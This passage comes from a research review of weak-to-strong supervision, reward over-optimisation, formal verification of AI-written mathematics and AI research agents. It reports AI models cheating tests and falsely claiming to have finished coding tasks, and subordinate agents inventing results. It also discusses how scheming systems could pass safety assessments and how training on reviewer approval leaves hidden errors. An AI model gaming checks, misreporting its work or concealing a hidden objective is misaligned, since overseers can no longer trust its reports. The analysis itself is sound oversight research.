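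The experiment therefore shows that simple labels can support a full production-scale training run for long outputs. It doesn't show that a weak supervisor could provide those labels, because the method doesn't use one. The method also requires a concept that the pretrained model already has, which rules out the preference for poems about the sun.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) uses ICM in the same way for moral judgments. ICM labelled 4,000 examples, a first reward model labelled the rest, and a second was trained on all of them. The second model was right on 71.3% to 75.4% of moral comparisons, close to a reward model trained on human labels. An error rate of about one in four is high for a reward model whose score a writer will be trained to maximise.

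### Why the highest-scoring reply can be a bad one

A judge can be right about typical replies and wrong about the ones it scores highest. Selecting replies by score, or training a writer on the score, favours those top-scoring replies, so the writing can get worse while the score still rises, which is called reward over-optimisation.

Take a writer that answers the tenant whose landlord has kept the deposit. Its replies are of three made-up kinds.

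| Kind of reply | How often the writer produces it | True quality out of 10 | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague but harmless | 70% | 5 | 5 |
| Sound, specific advice | 29% | 8 | 8 |
| Confident advice based on an invented law | 1% | 2 | 10 |

The judge scores 99% of replies exactly right. When it compares two random replies of different quality, it picks the better one about 95% of the time, far more often than the reward models above. Its only error is to overrate the invented law.

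Best-of-n picks an invented law whenever there is at least one among the n replies, which has probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. It picks a vague reply only if all n are vague, which has probability 0.7ⁿ. Otherwise it picks sound advice. The average true quality of the chosen reply is

2 · (1 − 0.99ⁿ) + 8 · (0.99ⁿ − 0.7ⁿ) + 5 · 0.7ⁿ

| Replies to choose from | Chance of picking an invented law | Average judge's score | Average true quality |
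|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5.92 | 5.84 |
| 4 | 4% | 7.36 | 7.04 |
| 8 | 8% | 7.98 | 7.36 |
| 16 | 15% | 8.29 | 7.10 |
| 64 | 47% | 8.95 | 5.15 |
| 256 | 92% | 9.85 | 2.46 |

Having the judge choose among up to eight replies improves quality a great deal. With more replies, quality falls, and at 64 it is worse than the writer's first attempt. The judge's average score rises throughout, so the decline can't be detected from that score.

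Reinforcement learning can produce the same rise and fall more slowly. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse a simplified writer that chooses from a finite list of outputs. In the simplest case, training pushes each output up or down by

(probability of the output) × (its score − the writer's current average score)

In the deposit example, the average score starts at 5.92. The push towards sound advice is 0.29 × 2.08 ≈ 0.60 and the push towards the invented law is 0.01 × 4.08 ≈ 0.04, so training mainly teaches sound advice at first. Once the writer gives sound advice almost every time, the average score is close to 8 and the push towards sound advice is close to zero. The invented law still scores about 2 points above average, so further training moves the writer towards it.

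Shang and colleagues prove that a judge's errors on outputs the writer rarely produces have a negligible effect over a given length of training. But for the guarantee to hold, those outputs must be exponentially rarer as training gets longer. Mistakes that are harmless in a short run can therefore matter if training continues.

Some of the judge's errors help train the writer. Suppose a writer gives a useless answer 60% of the time, a mediocre one 39% of the time and an excellent one 1% of the time, with true rewards of 0, 0.6 and 1. The average reward is 0.244. Training pushes the writer towards each answer by the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average, which is 0.39 × 0.356 ≈ 0.139 for the mediocre answer and 0.01 × 0.756 ≈ 0.008 for the excellent one. The writer therefore drifts towards mediocre answers and can stay there for a long time. If the judge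 wrongly gave the mediocre answer 0, only the excellent answer would get a positive push.

Reward models are usually evaluated by ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons they get right, which counts all mistakes equally. PGR on preference data is calculated from the same kind of accuracy. Shang and colleagues built versions of ranking accuracy that give more weight to harmful mistakes. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these versions were typically better at predicting a language model's performance after RLHF, but the correlation could still be weak. Recovering most of the gap in judging accuracy, as the automated researchers did in 2026, therefore suggests that a writer trained with the judge will perform well but doesn't guarantee it.

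### Measurements of judges choosing outputs

Programming tasks can be used to measure how often a judge misses a correct answer, because tests can show whether any of the sampled programs was correct. Sun and colleagues finetuned Code Llama 34B and trained a judge of the same size, both on introductory programming problems. The judge then picked one of 16 sampled programs for each problem, at three levels of difficulty.

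| Problems | One random sample passes | Judge's choice from 16 passes | At least one of 16 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory (100) | 19.0% | 30.0% | 44.0% |
| Interview (300) | 5.3% | 10.7% | 18.3% |
| Competition (100) | 2.0% | 3.0% | 8.0% |
| All (500) | 7.3% | 13.0% | 21.4% |

The judge raised the overall pass rate by about 6 points, two fifths of the roughly 14 points a perfect judge would have added. It achieved a similar share of the possible gain on the interview problems, which were harder than any in its training data. On the competition problems, it chose a working program for only three of the eight problems that had one. The study gave the judge at most 16 programs to choose from, so it can't show whether quality would fall with many more.

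*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a case in which choosing by a judge's score did worse than choosing at random. The researchers trained judges for image captions and generated images on two kinds of example. Some pairs contrasted a good caption with a copy with deliberately added errors. Others contrasted the writer's own successes and failures, as identified by a simple automatic check.

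Judges trained on added errors did not reduce how often the captions they chose mentioned objects missing from the picture. A judge trained on 3,462 pairs of the writer's own outputs cut that rate by 5.1 points compared with the writer's default caption, and by 4.1 points on a task it had not been trained on. But the same kind of training lowered the judge's accuracy on VL-RewardBench, a standard benchmark for such judges, so selecting the judge with the higher benchmark score would have meant keeping the one that was worse at choosing captions.

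The results for images were similar. An 8B judge trained on 3,000 verified pairs picked from 12 candidate images, and its picks passed the check 5.4 points more often than random picks (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 10.3). A 2B judge trained on altered captions did 6.5 points worse than random. The judges also differed in size, so the training data may not explain the whole difference.

This suggests that a practical fix is to keep retraining the judge on the writer's latest mistakes. In these experiments, though, an automatic check found the mistakes. For an essay or a research plan, the weak supervisor would have to find them, and the replies that most need correcting are the ones the judge rates highest.

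### Reinforcement learning with imperfect rewards

Few experiments use reinforcement learning to train a writer on a reward from a weaker source. One is in *SwS* (2025), which generates new mathematics problems in the areas where a model keeps failing. In this experiment, a generally weaker model supplied the reference answers, and the student earned a reward for matching them. The student improved further, although it had already outperformed the weaker model on most of the tests before this training.

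The researchers had the student attempt each problem first and used its success rate to choose problems of suitable difficulty. This also filtered out many problems with wrong reference answers because, as in *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, the two models rarely gave the same wrong number.

*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) tests a learned judge under longer optimisation, though the judge is not a weak one. PPO trains a second model, the critic, to predict how well a solution will turn out. The researchers first trained a writer and critic with correct labels, then froze the critic and used its verdicts as the reward. They set the cut-off for these verdicts on 512 solutions that a program had already marked, and the verdicts matched the program's on 93.4% of them.

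With the frozen judge and no further labels, the writer's average over four mathematics and science benchmarks rose from 40.0 to 41.1. It rose to 41.8 when the program kept checking every answer, so the frozen judge achieved about three fifths of a small gain. Scores rose on three benchmarks and fell from 71.4 to 70.0 on the fourth, AMC23.

In both experiments the final answers were short enough to check, so researchers could see whether the writer was improving. The judge's score alone would not have shown this, because a score can keep rising after quality starts to fall, as in the deposit example. People could read open-ended outputs instead, but researchers have seen human evaluators become less accurate on long outputs after a model was trained on their approval.

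## Can work that the supervisor could not specify be broken into small checks?

Someone who cannot judge a long piece of work as a whole may still be able to judge small parts of it. For example, a computer can run a million-line program on one input and compare the output with the expected one. If enough small checks could be combined into a reliable judgment of the whole, the gains on yes-or-no tasks would also matter for plans, large programs and research.

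Suppose an AI system writes a 200-page plan for moving a hospital's patient records to new software, and a manager who knows little about software has to approve it. The manager checks whether the plan includes a backup, stays within budget, and trains every nurse before the switch. The plan could pass every check and still be bad. The old software might also send drug orders to the pharmacy, which nobody who wrote the list of checks knew. The training might fall in the same week as the switch and leave the wards short of staff, although each date looks fine on its own. Or the hospital may be buying software to fix slow admissions when the cause is a shortage of beds.

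Adding checks helps only partly. A plan with 50 parts needs 50 checks on single parts, but it has 1,225 pairs of parts that could clash and 19,600 groups of three. Someone has to know which combinations matter, and a supervisor who could not have specified the work is unlikely to know.

The main kinds of check differ in what they can miss.

| Check | The small verdict | What can get through |
|---|---|---|
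| Test | Does the program give the expected output on this input? | Behaviour that no test covers |
| Formal proof | Does each step follow from the rules? | A theorem that differs from the one people meant |
| Rubric | Does the work meet this criterion? | Anything missing from the list of criteria |
| Pairwise comparison | Which of these two is better? | Two bad pieces of work |
| Critique or debate | Is this objection correct? | Flaws that no critic raises or that the judge misunderstands |

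### Tests and formal proofs

Tests suit programs because running them takes no judgment. But passing is weaker evidence that a program works when the system that wrote it was trying to pass the tests rather than solve the problem. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own reports on coding tasks that are impossible to complete, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Models may cheat much less on ordinary tasks, where an honest solution exists.

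Formal proofs are harder to cheat. An author writes a theorem and its proof in a language such as Lean, and a program checks that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier steps, so readers can know the proof is valid without following the argument. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August 2026, presents ten results on long-standing open problems. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, all ten came with Lean proofs that a machine can recheck.

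OpenAI's next release, on 6 October 2026, was much larger and less finished. It contained 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned that the results were at different stages of verification and that some unverified ones could contain errors. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

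OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting claims. OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the problems, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Infobae says that outside experts spotted the error.

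Without a formal proof, experts have to check the result. In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) described the correctness of research-level proofs as hard to establish without expert review. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the October manuscripts in his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one was formally verified. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

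Some of the manuscripts are also hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. An expert who cannot understand a proof cannot confirm it or say where it goes wrong.

Formalising more of the results would remove much of this work, and it need not be slow. OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to develop its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. But checking a proof does not establish that the formal statement is the intended one.

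The difference can be very small. The twin prime conjecture, for example, is that there are infinitely many pairs of primes two apart, such as 11 and 13. Here are two attempts to state it precisely.

- For every number N, there is a number p greater than N such that p is prime and p + 2 is prime.
- For every number N, there is a number p greater than N such that, if p is prime, then p + 2 is prime.

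The first version is the conjecture, but the second is trivially true. If N is 100, for example, p can be 102, which is not prime, so the condition after "if" is not met and the statement holds. Lean would correctly accept a proof of a few lines, but that proof would establish nothing about twin primes.

Mathematicians call such a statement vacuous. TauCetiProject, a Lean project, instructs its AI reviewers to look for vacuous statements and other faulty translations into formal language. People can look for them too, and formal proof saves the most effort here because a theorem's statement is usually far shorter than its proof. They must still check every definition the statement uses, though, and in advanced mathematics those definitions can build on many others.

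The reader also needs to know whether the formal statement matches what the author meant. According to OpenAI's account of the August release, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model that found the results also wrote the Lean versions. If it had misunderstood a problem, the same mistake could appear in both the argument and its formal statement. For a famous conjecture, a mathematician can check for this by comparing the formal statement with the published one.

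That comparison is impossible when nobody had asked the question. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the October questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suggested that the model had generated these questions itself, and OpenAI did not respond to the magazine on this point. If they are right, the model produced the question, the answer and perhaps the Lean translation of both. The computer can confirm that the theorem is true, but someone still has to decide whether it is new and whether it matters. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* notes that a formal proof does not establish either.

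OpenAI also gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published only the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Sutherland wants the company to publish the problems the model failed to solve as well. Without them, outsiders cannot tell which kinds of question the model handles badly.

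### Research graded by people who had already done it

Most research has no equivalent of Lean, so *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used experts to review an AI agent's work on questions they had already studied. The study took the central question from each of two papers that these experts had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. The agent did not see the papers. One question was about the personas that language models take on and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving an unfamiliar kind of data.

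Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days (including a one-day extension), $3,000 of model usage and separate computing credits. The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty servers and ran hundreds of experiments. The reviewers rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Personas paper | Tables paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
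| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |

A review form like this is a rubric, since it splits one verdict into several. On the first four rows, the papers total 8 and 7 points out of 16. The overall scores are much harsher because the reviewers decided that some flaws were fatal. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the tables paper, objected that the agent made "a huge leap" when it tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed. A criterion such as "the conclusions follow from the evidence" covers this flaw, but marking it correctly takes the same expertise as judging the paper.

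Checking the easy criteria found only minor faults. Both papers exceeded NeurIPS's nine-page limit, which would have been enough for the conference to reject them without review. Cutting a page would have fixed that without improving the research.

A pairwise comparison would have ranked the personas paper above the tables paper without showing that both had failed. A judge trained on annotators' choices between chat replies was 65.5% accurate, which suggests that people's comparisons are far from reliable even for much simpler work.

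AI reviews helped the agents find problems more than fix them. The agents could send drafts to an AI reviewer that saw only the paper, and to outside AI reviewing tools. These reviews raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. For example, both an AI reviewer and the human reviewer complained that the personas agent had picked conveniently easy traits to study. But the AI reviews listed fatal problems alongside many small ones, and the agents treated them as about equally important. They answered serious criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

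The AI reviewers' accuracy is uncertain. Over 15 rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer correctly never accepted a draft, but it mostly returned "weak reject" for papers that the experts rejected outright. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reviewer that rejected everything would have done as well, because there were no good papers to test it on. One outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that verdict in their final reports.

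The weak-to-strong test of critique used the much narrower task of comparing chat replies. Critique was one of the baselines that Wen and colleagues could not raise above a PGR of 0.23 by tuning.

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite verdicts and the judge rules on the point where they disagree. Suppose a solution has 1,024 steps and one of the systems claims that it contains an error. If that system must say which half contains the error, then which half of that half, and so on, ten rounds narrow the claim to a single step, and the judge checks only that step. This works when a solution is correct if and only if every step is correct. It wouldn't have helped much with the hospital plan, where each part was acceptable and the problem was how the parts fitted together or what was missing.

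Debate and some other methods try to strengthen a supervisor by splitting up its task. Bowkis and colleagues argue that some of the smaller questions will still need judgment. One example is how much an experiment on one AI system reveals about another. Splitting the task helps if each smaller question is easier to judge correctly than the original, and they consider it an open question how far this holds in AI safety research.

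The evidence from Kirgis and colleagues is early and covers only two questions. The reviewers had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that an AI system had written the papers. Some of the researchers disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near. A repeat of the tables question with GPT-5.6 Sol, using different software to run the agent, reproduced most of the failures. The researchers plan further tests with newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

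Expert judgment is not a fully reliable answer key either. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and 2021, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. Kirgis and colleagues' rejections were clear enough that such disagreement probably doesn't matter there, but a better AI-written paper would be much harder to grade.

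### Errors that reviewers miss

Bowkis and colleagues argue that the more dangerous case is wrong research that reviewers accept. They expect this on tasks where human judgment is systematically flawed, and expect it to be worse when AI agents do the research. Training an agent on people's approval removes the errors people notice and leaves the ones they miss.

Suppose an agent makes 20 noticeable errors and 5 hidden ones in every 100 papers. Reviewers catch 90% of the noticeable errors and 10% of the hidden ones. When developers train the agent on the reviewers' verdicts, the noticeable errors fall to 2, while the hidden errors stay at 5.

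| Per 100 papers | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that reviewers catch | 18.5 | 2.3 |
| Errors that reviewers miss | 6.5 | 4.7 |

The errors that survive review have fallen by little more than a quarter, although the research now looks eight times cleaner to the reviewers. If the agent also writes ten times as many papers as before, 47 errors get through instead of 6.5, and the reviewers have less time for each paper.

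In the example, each paper became slightly better, so optimising for approval doesn't by itself make AI research worse than human research. It has to combine with another factor, and Bowkis and colleagues suggest the volume of work, mistakes unlike those people make, and arguments too complex for people to follow. Training could also turn noticeable errors into hidden ones, for example by teaching an agent to present a weak result more persuasively.

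Their other main concern applies even when no single paper is wrong. Automated safety research would end in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next AI system is scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). Suppose ten papers each report a test that a safe system always passes and a scheming system passes one time in three. If people start with a 10% estimate of scheming and the tests are independent, ten passes cut that to about one in 530,000.

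Now suppose that all ten tests rely on the same assumption about how AI agents behave. If there is a 10% chance that the assumption is wrong, and a scheming system would then pass every test, the probability of scheming after ten passes is

0.1 × [0.9 × (1/3)¹⁰ + 0.1] / (0.1 × [0.9 × (1/3)¹⁰ + 0.1] + 0.9) ≈ 0.011

That is about 1.1%, nearly 6,000 times the first estimate. It would have been 1.2% after four papers, so the other six barely change it. A reviewer could check each of the ten papers carefully, approve them all, and still be badly wrong about the total.

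The October mathematics release contained a mild case of this. One sign error invalidated three manuscripts, so counting them as three separate successes would have been a mistake. The dependence between the papers was visible, and OpenAI could withdraw them within a day. Bowkis and colleagues point out that science usually corrects its mistakes like this, through later work and contact with reality. An overoptimistic safety assessment might lead people to deploy a dangerous system before anyone found the mistake.

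Kirgis and colleagues' agents did not behave much like the agents in Bowkis and colleagues' argument. Kirgis and colleagues' agents made errors that were obvious to the experts, and the researchers found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a more attractive conclusion. The agents tended to drop attractive claims and report negative results. In five cases, a subordinate agent invented or misreported results, and the main agent caught all five before the final draft. However, the researchers did not train the agents to satisfy these reviewers, and it is this kind of training that should concentrate errors where reviewers cannot see them. Bowkis and colleagues say that many current errors are relatively easy to catch. Their argument is a prediction about later systems, and it depends on how those systems learn.

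### Would success on gradable problems carry over?

Wen and colleagues are more hopeful. They write that solving weak-to-strong supervision in a general way "would unlock bootstrapping" on problems without an objective score, although the problem on which their agents reached a PGR of 0.97 was outcome-gradable.

1. Agents search for a method that trains a strong model well from a weak supervisor, using problems with an answer key to score each attempt.
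2. The method itself never uses the key, so people can apply it to problems that have none.
3. People, or AI systems they already trust, act as the weak supervisor on hard research judgments.
4. The strong model learns to make those judgments better than its supervisor, and it can then do or evaluate research that nobody can grade.

Step 2 is the argument's main strength. Researchers would use an answer key to measure the method during development but would not need one to apply it, much as a doctor can use a thermometer without the instruments that calibrated it. Bowkis and colleagues do not rule this route out, and they list generalisation from easier tasks as one of the two leading approaches to hard-to-supervise work, alongside scalable oversight.

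The two groups disagree about whether success on problems with an answer key can show that a method will also work on problems without one. Bowkis and colleagues object that nobody can measure how well a method generalises to a task that nobody can grade. Researchers would need either a theory that reliably predicts generalisation or a better way of judging the hard task.

Adding more test problems doesn't settle whether a method will work in areas where answers can't be graded. Suppose the method works in 20 out of 20 gradable areas. If a new area were drawn at random from the same pool, researchers could be 95% confident that the chance of failure there was below about 14%. But ungradable areas are not a random draw from that pool. They lack an answer key, often because people cannot reliably recognise good work in them, so the supervisor's errors there may be different in kind.

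Wen and colleagues' failures in transferring their agents' ideas to code and to a production model give some reason for caution. They conclude that the ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models the agents used to find them. If a method can fail to transfer from one gradable problem to another, success on several such problems is weak evidence that it will work on ungradable ones. On the other hand, the agents had a few days and small models, so nobody should expect their methods to be the general solution the argument requires.

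A common objection to automated research is that AI agents lack research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. Wen and colleagues reply that, if final results are the only measure of taste, having many different ideas may do just as well. But their agents had a score for every attempt. Variety was not enough for Kirgis and colleagues' agents, which had no score to help them pick the best idea. These agents also started with several ideas, which the original authors found reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, but they dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. The agent working on tables abandoned all six of its approaches within 14 hours and spent much of the remaining time defending a negative result.

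Wen and colleagues found that checking their agents' ideas took far less time than coming up with them would have, but they expect hard-to-verify ideas to appear if developers reward only the outcome. They propose training agents to make their work easy for people to understand. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* measures its agents' success with public benchmarks and automated audits, and warns that this success may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

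Researchers can partly test the disputed premise on problems whose answers exist but are out of the supervisor's reach. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that experts can judge and non-experts cannot, and research finished too recently for the model to have learned about it. A non-expert could then supervise the model, and the experts or the published result would show whether the model had gone beyond its supervisor. These tests could refute the premise if methods that succeed on ordinary benchmarks fail them. Success would make the premise more plausible, but only for work that some people can already judge.

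## What experiment would isolate the effect of the answer format?

To test whether short, fixed answers inflate weak-to-strong gains, researchers would have to change only the answer format. Shi and colleagues came close in an appendix to their work on school mathematics. They trained a student on a supervisor's worked solutions to GSM8K problems, then repeated the experiment with the answers alone.

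| GSM8K accuracy | Worked solutions | Answers alone |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 74.8% | 14.6% |
| Student | 75.2% | 13.6% |
| Strong ceiling | 80.4% | 30.9% |
| PGR | 0.07 | −0.06 |

The longer format did better, contrary to the worry about narrow answers, but the differences are small. With worked solutions, the student solved about 5 more of the 1,319 test problems than its supervisor, and with answers alone it solved about 13 fewer.

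Leaving out the working also cut the supervisor's accuracy to a fifth, so the student learned from much worse answers as well as shorter ones. Shi and colleagues think that written steps let the student check the supervisor's reasoning, but a training set full of wrong answers could alone explain the failure. The student had to produce the number itself in both formats, so neither was a fixed-label task.

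### Why comparing existing results does not settle it

In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used the same five weak supervisors on SciQ, a yes-or-no task, and slot filling, a writing task. In slot filling, the model reads a command to a home assistant and writes out details such as the name of a restaurant. The scores below are averages over the five supervisors.

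| | SciQ, yes or no | Slot filling |
|---|---|---|
| Student | Qwen-7B | Llama 2 7B |
| Weakly labelled examples | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Scoring | Accuracy | Partial credit for near matches |
| Weak supervisors | 71.2 | 66.6 |
| Naive students | 80.9 | 68.1 |
| Strong ceiling | 89.8 | 74.8 |
| PGR | 0.52 | 0.18 |

The confidence loss raised PGR to 0.63 on SciQ and left it at about 0.17 on slot filling. The student model, the subject, the number of examples and the scoring all changed along with the answer format, and any of them could have caused the difference. These results are therefore not good evidence that gains shrink when the student has to write.

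Another comparison suggests the opposite. Shi and colleagues' filtering method raised PGR by 1.13 on GSM8K but by only 0.11 on SciQ, where the answers were yes or no. The student models also differed, with Llama 3 70B on GSM8K and Qwen-14B on SciQ, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the format either.

### One set of questions in four formats

A cleaner experiment would start from questions that have one correct answer and a worked solution. One problem that would work in all four formats says that Bob has 10 roommates and John has five more than twice as many. The last column shows what happens to the supervisor's mistake of forgetting to double Bob's number.

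| Format | What the student sees | What the supervisor teaches |
|---|---|---|
| True/false | "John has 25 roommates." | "False" |
| Multiple choice | 15, 20, 25 or 30 | "15" |
| Short answer | "How many roommates does John have?" | "15" |
| Written solution | The same question, with a request for working | "John has 10 + 5 = 15 roommates." |

The experiment could then run as follows.

1. **Choose the questions.** They should be newer than both models' training data and make sense without answer options. A model that sees only the options should score no better than chance.
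2. **Choose one weak and one strong model.** Both keep their ordinary output layer in every format. In 2023, Burns and colleagues gave the models a two-way output for yes-or-no tasks, which would be one more difference between the formats.
3. **Have the supervisor write one solution to each question.** The researchers derive the supervision for all four formats from that solution, so the supervisor's mistakes are the same throughout.
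4. **Train a student in each format.** All the students learn from the same questions.
5. **Train a ceiling model in each format,** using correct answers.
6. **Test every student in all four formats,** and repeat the experiment with several random seeds and other pairs of models.

Step 3 keeps the supervisor's knowledge constant, but its accuracy can change. Suppose the supervisor gets 40% of the short answers right, and a third of its mistakes match the wrong answer in the false version of the statement. It would label 40% of true statements and 80% of false ones correctly, or 60% overall.

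Step 3 is also somewhat artificial, because a real supervisor might recognise 25 as correct even if it couldn't have worked it out. Researchers should therefore repeat the experiment with the weak model answering separately in each format. The difference between the two versions' results would show how much an easier format helps the supervisor rather than the student.

Even if the supervisor were equally accurate in both formats, its supervision could be more useful in one of them, because a student gains more from a supervisor whose knowledge differs from its own. Measuring how similar the two models are in each format before training would show whether the format changed how well they complement each other. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* measured similarity before training for 12 pairs of models.

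The instructions also have to match. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes finetuned models that seemed to have a 3.0-point deficit on common-sense questions. When the researchers repeated the same 300 questions with letter-only answers, the deficit became a 1.7-point advantage, and they withdrew the claim. Letter-only answers did not work for logic questions, where the base model scored below chance. Each format therefore needs a version with reasoning before the answer and a version without it.

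Training on the same number of questions in each format may not make the comparison fair. *A Few More Examples May Be Worth Billions of Parameters* (2021) removed the options from three multiple-choice datasets. Extra training examples had improved the multiple-choice results, but with open questions almost all the improvement came from using larger models. An experimenter who used a single training-set size could mistake this for a difference in weak-to-strong learning, so the experiment should use several sizes.

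Step 6 tests whether students learned the subject or only the format. In *Omni-Thinker* (2025), a model trained to write out full answers scored 51% on a free-form version of MMLU-Pro, while one trained to choose letters scored 41%. The letter model did slightly better on multiple-choice prompts. But *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) rewrote hard open problems as easier multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank questions with the same answers, and concluded that the reasoning a model learned from these helped it with open problems. Neither experiment used a weak supervisor.

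### Labels, demonstrations and judgments

Crossing the four formats with three kinds of supervision gives 12 combinations, but only eight are distinct. In the true/false format, a label is also a demonstration, and telling the student that "true" is wrong is the same as telling it that the answer is "false". With four options, a judgment of "wrong" leaves three possibilities, so it gives the student less information than a label.

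| Format | Label | Demonstration | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True/false | The supervisor's answer | Same as the label | Same as the label |
| Multiple choice | The supervisor's choice | Same as the label | Whether the student's choice is right |
| Short answer | The supervisor's answer | Same as the label | Whether the student's answer is right |
| Written solution | The final answer only | The whole solution | Whether the student's solution is right |

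Judgments are often used with reinforcement learning and demonstrations with finetuning, so the training method could also differ between conditions. To avoid this, the student could write several answers to each question and then finetune on those the supervisor approves. When the label is only a final answer, the student could finetune on its own solutions that reach that answer.

Demonstrations need an extra control because even solutions with wrong final answers, the only kind Yuan and colleagues gave some of their students, can teach a student to write out its reasoning. A control group could learn from the supervisor's solutions to unrelated problems. Any gain in that group would come from the style of the solutions, not from the supervisor's knowledge of the subject.

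### Why PGR can mislead across formats

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the gap between supervisor and ceiling that the student closes, so a student that gains 10 points in each of two formats will have a lower PGR in the format with the larger gap.

| | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True/false | 70% | 80% | 90% | 0.5 |
| Written solution | 10% | 20% | 60% | 0.2 |

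PGR makes the true/false result look more than twice as good, although the raw gain is the same. The raw gain misleads too, because guessing alone scores 50% on true/false questions. The usual correction is

corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

which turns the true/false scores into 40%, 60% and 80%. The student has then gained 20 points, compared with 10 on written solutions. PGR is still 0.5, because the correction shifts and stretches all three scores in the same way. Chance correction therefore makes gains easier to compare but does nothing to PGR.

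Longer solutions lower PGR even when the student learns equally well. Suppose the supervisor gets each step right 70% of the time, the student 80% and the ceiling model 90%, with independent errors across steps.

| What the researchers score | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 70% | 80% | 90% | 0.50 |
| Four steps, all correct | 24% | 41% | 66% | 0.41 |
| Ten steps, all correct | 3% | 11% | 35% | 0.25 |

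PGR halves between the first and last rows, although the models are the same. A drop of this size between true/false answers and written solutions would therefore not show that weak supervision works worse on longer outputs. Researchers should also grade the individual steps of the written solutions, to compare gains on the same unit of work.

PGR is unstable when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is small. In Cui and colleagues' slot-filling task, the supervisor OPT-1.3B was 8.3 points below the ceiling. Its student's score had a standard deviation of 5.9 points over three runs, so PGR had a standard deviation of 0.715 around an average of −0.066. That is too much variation to support a firm conclusion.

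Test set size also matters. One of Shi and colleagues' students had a PGR of 1.20 on 500 MATH problems and 0.99 on 5,000, so it seemed to beat the ceiling only on the smaller test. Another student's PGR fell from 1.00 to 0.76. When the gap between the weak supervisor and the ceiling is 8.2 points, one question in the 500-question test changes PGR by about 0.024.

With 2,000 test questions and scores near 50%, the student's score has a standard error of about 1.1 points. That alone gives PGR a standard error of about 0.06 if the gap between the two models' scores is 20 points, and 0.28 if it is 4 points. The gap should therefore be large in all four formats, or the PGR estimate will be too imprecise to be of much use in the format where it is smallest.

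Averaging PGR over datasets can make the problem worse. Suppose a supervisor, student and ceiling model score 60, 70 and 80 on one dataset and 70, 73 and 71 on another. The PGRs are 0.5 and 3, which average 1.75. Averaging the scores first gives 65, 71.5 and 75.5, and a PGR of 0.62. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) used a version of PGR and averaged the scores first for this reason.

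PGR also leaves out a useful baseline: the strong model finetuned directly on the correct answers used to train the supervisor. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) therefore reports an outperforming ratio, which divides the error of that directly trained model by the error of the weakly supervised student. A ratio below 1 means that direct finetuning produced the better model.

### Counting the supervisor's mistakes in the student

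Students can improve in accuracy by the same amount while copying very different numbers of their supervisors' mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that naively finetuned students often agreed with their supervisors noticeably more than the supervisors were right, so the students must have copied some errors. In a few settings, the confidence loss brought agreement below the student's own accuracy, meaning that the student matched the correct answers more often than its supervisor's answers.

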